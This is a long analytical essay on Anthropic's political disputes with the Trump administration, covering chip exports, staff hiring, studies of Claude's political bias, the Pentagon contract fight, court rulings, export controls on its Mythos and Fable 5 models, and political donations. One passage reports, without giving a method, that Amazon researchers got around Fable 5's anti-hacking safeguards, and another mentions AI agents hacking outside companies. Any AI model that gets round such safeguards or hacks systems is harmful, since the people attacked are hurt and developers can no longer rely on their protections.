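In its July response to the Action Plan, Anthropic had listed three disagreements. It wanted the plan to do more to make developers report publicly on safety testing. It said it would keep opposing proposals to stop states from protecting their citizens against powerful AI if the federal government failed to act, so its objection extended beyond one clause in one bill. It also criticized the administration for letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China.

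The chip dispute was the most serious of these. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It is slower than the company's best chips at training a model from scratch, but it moves data in and out of memory quickly, which matters when a finished model is generating text. Newer models do better when they generate long chains of reasoning before answering, and developers also train them on large amounts of model-generated text. Anthropic therefore argued that the H20 was more valuable than one would expect from its raw speed. Huawei made chips with more computing power, but not enough of them, and no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth.

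Anthropic had asked for controls on the H20 in March. The administration restricted the chip that spring, then reversed the decision in July. Anthropic had also wanted to tighten the Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration regulation of January 2025 that limited chip sales to most countries. The rule let buyers in many countries order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because it feared smuggling. The Trump administration rescinded the rule.

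The October statement contains very little of this. Amodei wrote that the real danger to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips", but he put this in a passage defending state laws and did not mention that the administration had allowed the sales. A reader new to the subject could finish the statement without learning that he and the White House disagreed about chips.

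On chip exports to China, Amodei sided with Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, two Republican senators who wanted tighter controls. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of partisanship, since Anthropic was disagreeing with the White House from the hawkish side. In its March submission, the company had also traced the chip restrictions back to Trump's first term. Anthropic stands to benefit from tighter controls, because fewer chips in China means weaker Chinese competitors. But Amodei said the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies, and that no other frontier AI company had done the same.

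### The advisory council

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had hired "Republicans and Democrats alike" and had an advisory council that included senior former Trump officials. This was the National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, which Anthropic had announced on 27 August 2025, seven weeks before Sacks's post.

*Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, in Intelligence Community News, lists the advisory council's eleven founding members and describes its purpose. The council was to help the United States and its close allies keep a technological advantage. Members would look for uses of AI in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, help Anthropic work with government, and support industry standards for national security uses.

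| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Official in Trump's first administration | Patrick Shanahan, acting defence secretary; Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, head of nuclear security; Josh Hodges, National Security Council |
| Official under Obama or Biden | David Cohen, deputy director of the CIA; Christopher Fonzone, senior government lawyer; Jill Hruby, head of nuclear security |
| Republican side of Congress | Roy Blunt, senator for Missouri; Richard Fontaine, adviser to Senator John McCain |
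| Democratic side of Congress | Jon Tester, senator for Montana; Mike Kuiken, adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer |
| Career civil servant | Dave Luber, head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency |

The council included three former Trump officials and three people who had served under Obama or Biden. One member from each party had sat in Congress. Counting congressional advisers as well, five members had Republican backgrounds and five had Democratic ones. Gordon-Hagerty held the same job under Trump that Hruby held under Biden. Anthropic evidently took care to balance the council, and Amodei described it accurately.

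### The hiring dispute

Sacks, however, had complained about Anthropic's staff. The Daily Beast named four people the company had taken on from the Biden administration by mid-2025. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, led Anthropic's national security policy. Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic aide who had also run the AI Safety Institute, became head of "beneficial deployments". Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, advised the company. Benjamin Merkel, Biden's former liaison with the Senate, became a legislative analyst.

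A council on national security does not offset these people's influence. Its members advise part-time on how government might use AI, and its stated purpose does not cover state laws or transparency rules, the subjects on which Sacks accused Anthropic of serving the left. An employee who drafts policy positions every day probably influences them more than a former senator who attends meetings. Fontaine may be an exception, since he also belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

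The Information reported a more damaging episode. In June 2025, after months of searching, Anthropic came close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, then called off the appointment and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. The Biden hires had annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI, according to two people familiar with the matter. Clark said a new main contact in Washington would report to Heck, but would not say which party that person came from. Anthropic may have had good reasons for preferring Heck, but it passed up a chance to put a Republican in charge of dealing with a Republican government.

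Sacks returned to the subject on 1 March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in a post responding to a December 2024 video of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen recalling his meetings with Biden officials. Andreessen said they told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies", which the government would control and protect from competition. Sacks agreed and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over". MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that the post drew nearly 60 million views.

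In this version, which combines the charges of partisanship and regulatory capture, the Democrats planned to protect a few large AI companies and the planners then went to work for one. The accusation would be serious if the people in Andreessen's meetings were the people Anthropic hired, but Sacks offered no evidence that they were, and Andreessen named nobody in the remarks that MRC Free Speech America quoted.

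Sacks could have made a better case by citing Buchanan. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* described his role in Biden's limits on chip exports, which Anthropic then urged Trump to keep, so a former official and his new company did want the same policy. But Anthropic may have sought him out because it already agreed with him, and the Republican senators Cotton and Hawley were also on its side on this policy.

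Amodei had said that every major AI company hired from both parties and from recent administrations. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) provides a partial check on that claim. It found 22 former senior Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta as of August 2026. The group opposes such hiring and wants Democrats to keep their distance from the industry. Its figures are not adjusted for company size, but they make it hard to argue that only Anthropic hires this way.

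Fox News reported in March 2026 that the wider policy and communications staff included people who had worked for Schumer, for the Democratic congressman Jay Inslee and for the 2020 Biden campaign, and that Heck had become head of public policy that month. It also found three Republicans in policy jobs, including Mary Croghan, who had served in Trump's first administration, and Leah Graham, who had worked in George W. Bush's administration and at the Republican National Committee. So Amodei was right that Anthropic hired from both parties, although the most senior policy posts that Fox News and The Information described went to Democrats.

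Later appointments narrowed the gap. In February 2026 Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined the board of directors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Directors can help hire and fire executives, so Liddell is a better answer to Sacks than anyone on the advisory council. The board already included Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* reported that he had given Democrats more than $20 million. The Daily Beast reported that Harrison Fields, a deputy White House press secretary until August 2025, had been consulting quietly for Anthropic since 2025. Anthropic has since recruited Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked in the Obama White House, as its first chief global affairs officer.

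### The bias studies Amodei cited

Last, Amodei addressed whether Claude leans left, denying that Anthropic's models were "uniquely politically biased". Sacks's phrase about "Woke AI" had referred to regulation, but the White House was also concerned about bias in chatbots. In July 2025 Trump had barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas", so Anthropic could have lost its government customers if it gained a reputation for bias.

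Amodei's first source was Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. David Rozado measured 20 chatbots in four ways:

- He had them write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, then compared the wording with speeches in Congress. He used 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans.
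- He had an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, label the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- He had the same model score how warmly the chatbots wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists.
- He gave each chatbot three political quizzes, ten times each.

The four measures use different scales, so Rozado converted each result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all the chatbots, and then averaged each chatbot's four scores. This method only ranks chatbots against one another, so a good rank does not mean that a chatbot is neutral.

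Claude 3.5 Sonnet came sixth from the least biased end. Rozado wrote that even the top six had "a moderate left-leaning tilt". Amodei claimed that Claude was less biased than models from "most of the other major providers", which is true or false depending on the models compared. Claude did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came 17th, Google's Gemini 1.5 models, which came last, and Meta's Llama 3 models. Of the well-known flagship chatbots, only xAI's Grok beat it. But Google, Meta and the French company Mistral each had a small, older or free model that ranked above Claude. If each company is judged by its best result, Anthropic beats OpenAI and loses to the other four. Comparing flagships is fairer because most people use those, so I would accept the claim if it is limited to flagships.

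His second source was a May 2025 Stanford study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest.

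Anthropic could therefore have ranked no worse than third of the eight. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, placed it in the middle and described it as left-leaning. This supports Amodei's claim that the data gave "no reason to single out Anthropic". He also wrote that no model from any company was fully balanced in every reply, and he did not claim that Claude was neutral, which the data would not have supported.

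Grok was the second least biased chatbot in Rozado's ranking, but xAI's models were the second most slanted in the Stanford study. The studies tested different versions and measured different things, and a company can improve its rank by choosing which study to cite. Amodei also left out an August 2025 study by the American Enterprise Institute, another conservative think tank. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), that study found that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek all rated left-leaning think tanks above right-leaning ones. It would have helped him argue that Claude was not "uniquely" biased, but weakened any claim that it was unbiased.

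Elon Musk has campaigned against "woke" AI, yet people still judged his company's Grok models to lean left. A chatbot's slant can therefore differ from its maker's politics, so Claude's slant is poor evidence that Anthropic is working for the Democrats.

### Tests after the statement

In November 2025, Anthropic published its own test of political even-handedness in chatbots. The test gave each chatbot pairs of requests on the same political topic, one written from the left and one from the right, and an AI grader checked whether both got equally helpful answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent, compared with 97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*. Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, before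 Trump returned to office.

The company released the test for others to use and acknowledged that nobody agrees on how to define or measure political bias, Axios reported in *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). The main grader was Claude itself. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models' grades differed most for Llama 4. Hall, one of the Stanford researchers, argued in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that companies should not grade themselves. His team had found that AI graders' judgments of what was slanted often differed from those of ordinary Americans. When the team repeated its survey in late summer 2025, people saw every major model except Gemini as left-leaning, with Grok the furthest left.

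In June 2026 the Washington Post ran an independent test, described in Schaul (2026), *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* It put the Stanford questions to six models, asked for answers of no more than 30 words, and had a reporter mark whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 per cent of its answers and both sides in the other 57 per cent. The left-only share was 80 per cent for GPT-5.5, 40 per cent for Grok 4.3 and 7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

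Anthropic replied that few people use Claude this way and that its answers normally have more room for context. The 30-word limit makes it harder to present two sides, but Gemini presented both 93 per cent of the time under the same limit. The result is also compatible with Claude's high score on Anthropic's own test, because a chatbot can help a conservative and a progressive equally well with their essays and still lean left when answering a direct question.

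The gap between Claude and Grok is one answer out of 30, so Amodei's claim that Claude was not uniquely biased held up eight months later. His claim that Anthropic was making "rapid progress" towards neutrality seems less well supported, because Google was far ahead.

### How commentators read the statement

Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* covered the statement as a straightforward policy announcement, though it wrongly reported that Amodei had said Claude's answers had no detectable bias. 404 Media was harsher, writing that he "directly grovels to Trump" and that he was trying to calm investors who had watched a White House official attack the company.

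"Grovels" seems too strong. The warmest thing Amodei wrote about Trump personally was that they'd had a good conversation, and in the same statement he defended SB 53 and attacked chip sales to China. The point about investors is plausible, but 404 Media offered no evidence for it beyond the timing.

Axios thought Anthropic was under pressure to do damage control, but also that it was "staying true to the positions it has held all along". Both descriptions fit. Anthropic had already taken almost every position in the statement by September. But in July it had devoted a section to chip exports and criticized the administration's "recent reversal" on the H20, and Amodei's October statement repeated the argument about chip exports without that criticism.

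## Relations with the administration and both parties after the statement

Six weeks after his statement, Amodei took its message to Washington, where he met administration officials and senators from both parties on 4 December 2025, according to Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. They discussed AI policy, export controls and how America and its democratic allies could win the AI race. Anthropic's spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive". Amodei still wanted strict limits on chip sales to China. That same week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was discussing exports with Trump and Republican lawmakers.

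Any goodwill Amodei won lasted twelve weeks at most. His emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who handled the Pentagon's side of a contract dispute, began on the day of those meetings.

### Two limits on military use

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), officials told Anthropic in autumn 2025 that it must first drop all its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

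Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic's limits on these two uses were written terms that it had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see how the military used Claude. The same limits had applied when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the company the July 2025 defence agreement.

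The Pentagon objected to letting a vendor decide how it could use AI. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered on 9 January 2026 that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might be tampered with, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

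A military can reasonably refuse to let a supplier choose among its legal missions, whichever party is in power. Michael also had a more specific worry that was unrelated to party. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

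Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, though he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth condemned the company's "defective altruism", a pun on effective altruism, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, as Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounted.

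Sacks had used this vocabulary about a California disclosure law four months earlier, and Trump was now using it about a dispute over weapons and surveillance. It fits the dispute even less well than it fit the law. Many people on the right dislike government surveillance of Americans, and Reason, a libertarian magazine, criticized the punishment.

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted the "any lawful use" wording but said the contract stated that domestic surveillance was already illegal. After criticism, it conceded that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and negotiated further restrictions on intelligence agencies, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. The Pentagon was therefore willing to accept some limits on surveillance from another company. But OpenAI had conceded the principle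 that Anthropic would not, which is enough to explain the different treatment without reference to politics.

### The leaked memo

Amodei gave a different explanation in a message to staff on 27 February, which The Information published on 4 March. He wrote that the administration's "real reasons" for disliking Anthropic included that "we haven't donated to Trump (while OpenAI/Greg have donated a lot)". Greg is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to The Decoder, he and his wife gave $25 million to a Trump super PAC. Amodei added that Anthropic had not offered "dictator-style praise" and had supported AI regulation, "which is against their agenda". He also called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

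The next day Amodei apologized. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he said that he regretted the message's tone, that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and that it was out of date. He did not say which of its claims he no longer believed. Newcomer, a technology newsletter, wrote that the message was true but its timing was terrible.

The timing probably hurt Anthropic. Semafor reported that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute until the memo leaked. Amodei said that talks with the Pentagon had been productive, but Michael then announced that there was no active negotiation.

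The memo also makes the October statement look less candid. Amodei had presented the trouble there as inaccurate claims that the facts could correct. If he believed in February that the administration wanted donations and praise, he can't have expected facts to help much. Yet one of the reasons he gave for the trouble, support for regulation, is an ordinary policy disagreement, and Sacks had named it too.

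In public, Amodei returned to the October approach. He wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences" and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the military found a replacement. He also said the company would sue.

### The court rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government had designated it under two laws. The cases have so far had opposite results.

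| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Judges upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. It has no access to models once the military deploys them | Yes. It shapes each new version of Claude through training |
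| Why did the government act? | To punish the company for criticizing it | Because the company refused a contract term |

In March, Lin had already blocked the designation and Trump's order to agencies while the case continued. Her August ruling relied heavily on the government's conduct. Officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the designation, telling it "we are very close here", and by the summer they were discussing sensitive work with its new model, Mythos. She concluded that officials who feared sabotage would not have behaved this way, and that they wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing them.

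The appeal judges interpreted a broader law, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, pointed out that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She thought the law covered deception, not a contractor that openly enforces terms the government dislikes.

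Henderson's reading seems better. The majority's view makes almost any AI developer a potential risk, because every developer decides how its next model will behave. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

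Neither court found that the government had punished Anthropic for favouring Democrats. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, which could also have happened to a company run by Republicans. The D.C. majority did not accept the finding of retaliation. Republican presidents appointed all three appeal judges, including Henderson.

### Mythos and the export controls

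While government lawyers defended the designation, other officials were trying to get more of Anthropic's technology. In April 2026 the company had given a small number of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding ways to break into software. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described one group of officials phasing out the company's models while another worked to expand agencies' access to them. The National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

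Mythos also changed the administration's policy. In February 2025 Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By May 2026 the White House was discussing a formal government review of new models before release, and it opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Amodei's diplomacy had little to do with this limited improvement in relations. Officials both wanted and feared Mythos, and would have done so whatever he had said in October.

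On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use with safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The following day the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). The department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not comply without disabling the models for everybody.

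The government gave security as its reason, and the concern was real. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards. Having asked the government to take such dangers seriously, it could hardly object in principle when the government did. But the method is open to objection, because Anthropic had no earlier warning that the government considered Fable 5 a threat, and Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about every leading laboratory's models. The Pentagon dispute had also deepened hostility to Anthropic among Trump's technology officials, so dislike may have led to a shorter deadline even if it did not cause the order.

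On 26 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would relax the controls, and it lifted them after the company added safeguards. The same day, OpenAI said it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Fortune (2026) reported. The government restrained OpenAI even though the company's president was a large Trump donor, which is the best evidence that the June action was more than a partisan grudge. Still, the government treated Anthropic more harshly, giving it an ultimatum after its release rather than a request beforehand.

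### Political money

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded the group's network to back candidates from both parties.

Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to an allied super PAC. He and five Anthropic employees gave more than $2.2 million in total, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. The super PAC supports congressional candidates who favour mandatory testing and audits of AI. Its main opponent is Leading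 the Future, which has backers from OpenAI and wants lighter federal rules. The two sides spent more than $29 million on primaries in New York alone.

In July Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That is a large sum for a group supposedly serving the left, but it pays for persuasion, so it does not show how the group divides its spending between Republican and Democratic candidates. By October Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown had begun giving to Republican causes. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, called him Amodei's "White House whisperer". The timing suggests that Anthropic had accepted the point of its own leaked memo.

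Critics on the right pointed to Anthropic's backers and allies. The Washington Examiner put the backers' gifts to Democrats at $174 million, and Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, wrote that the company's allies also supported organizations that warn about AI. The $174 million came from investors, who give for many reasons and do not set Anthropic's policy. Crozier's point is more relevant, because lawmakers may think several groups are warning them independently when the same circle of people funds those groups.

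Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) made a broader complaint about both camps. It counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterm elections, and compared this with the methods of the cryptocurrency, oil and drug industries. If the total includes both of Anthropic's gifts, the company supplied about a fifth of it. This criticism is harder to answer than the charge of partisanship, because giving to both parties helps show that a company isn't partisan, but a company that wanted to write its own rules whoever won would do the same.

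### The effective altruism memo

In September 2026 a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported in *Scoop* that its author was a Trump political adviser from outside the White House. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The mention of shrimp referred to some members' concern for animal welfare. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network. Daniela's husband had once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety work.

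Anthropic had for some time denied a connection to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles on which Anthropic trains Claude, said it was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has said he is not a member of the movement.

These denials rule out less than they seem to, because a person can reject the label and still share the movement's ideas, donors and friends. The family tie is also a fact. But the memo exaggerates Amodei's connection to effective altruism. It wrongly places him at the foundation of the movement, which was started by Oxford philosophers, chiefly William MacAskill and Toby Ord. It also lists abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without directly linking any of them to him.

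The memo is better evidence about the administration than about Anthropic. One source close to the administration called Amodei "the embodiment of an ideology and globalist approach". Officials had earlier advised against Trump meeting him because "Dario's a little too weird", and the White House and its allies thought Anthropic had too many "Biden-era liberals, Democrats and strange Californians". A policy statement could not have resolved these objections. By then Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slower AI development, after AI agents hacked outside companies, yet Trump's allies chose Amodei as the face of "doomerism". Sources told Curi and Caputo that his politics and his focus on safety made him an easy foil.

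Effective altruism has critics among Democrats as well as on the right. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and its talk of AI safety "bullshit".

### Concern in both parties

The people worried about AI in 2026 included many Republicans. Platformer reported that Trump officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills that would impose safety and transparency requirements on AI companies. They would not have needed to do this if only Democrats wanted such laws. Public anger about data centres was also putting the administration at odds with its own voters, although people can oppose a data centre over electricity bills without worrying about losing control of AI. In Congress, Republicans were helping to write both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate's bill.

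Trump partly softened his own position on AI risk. On 14 September he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a federal task force on superintelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

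The change had limits. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Anthropic's June proposal would presumably count as robust regulation, as would the FRONTIER Act, despite its Republican sponsor.
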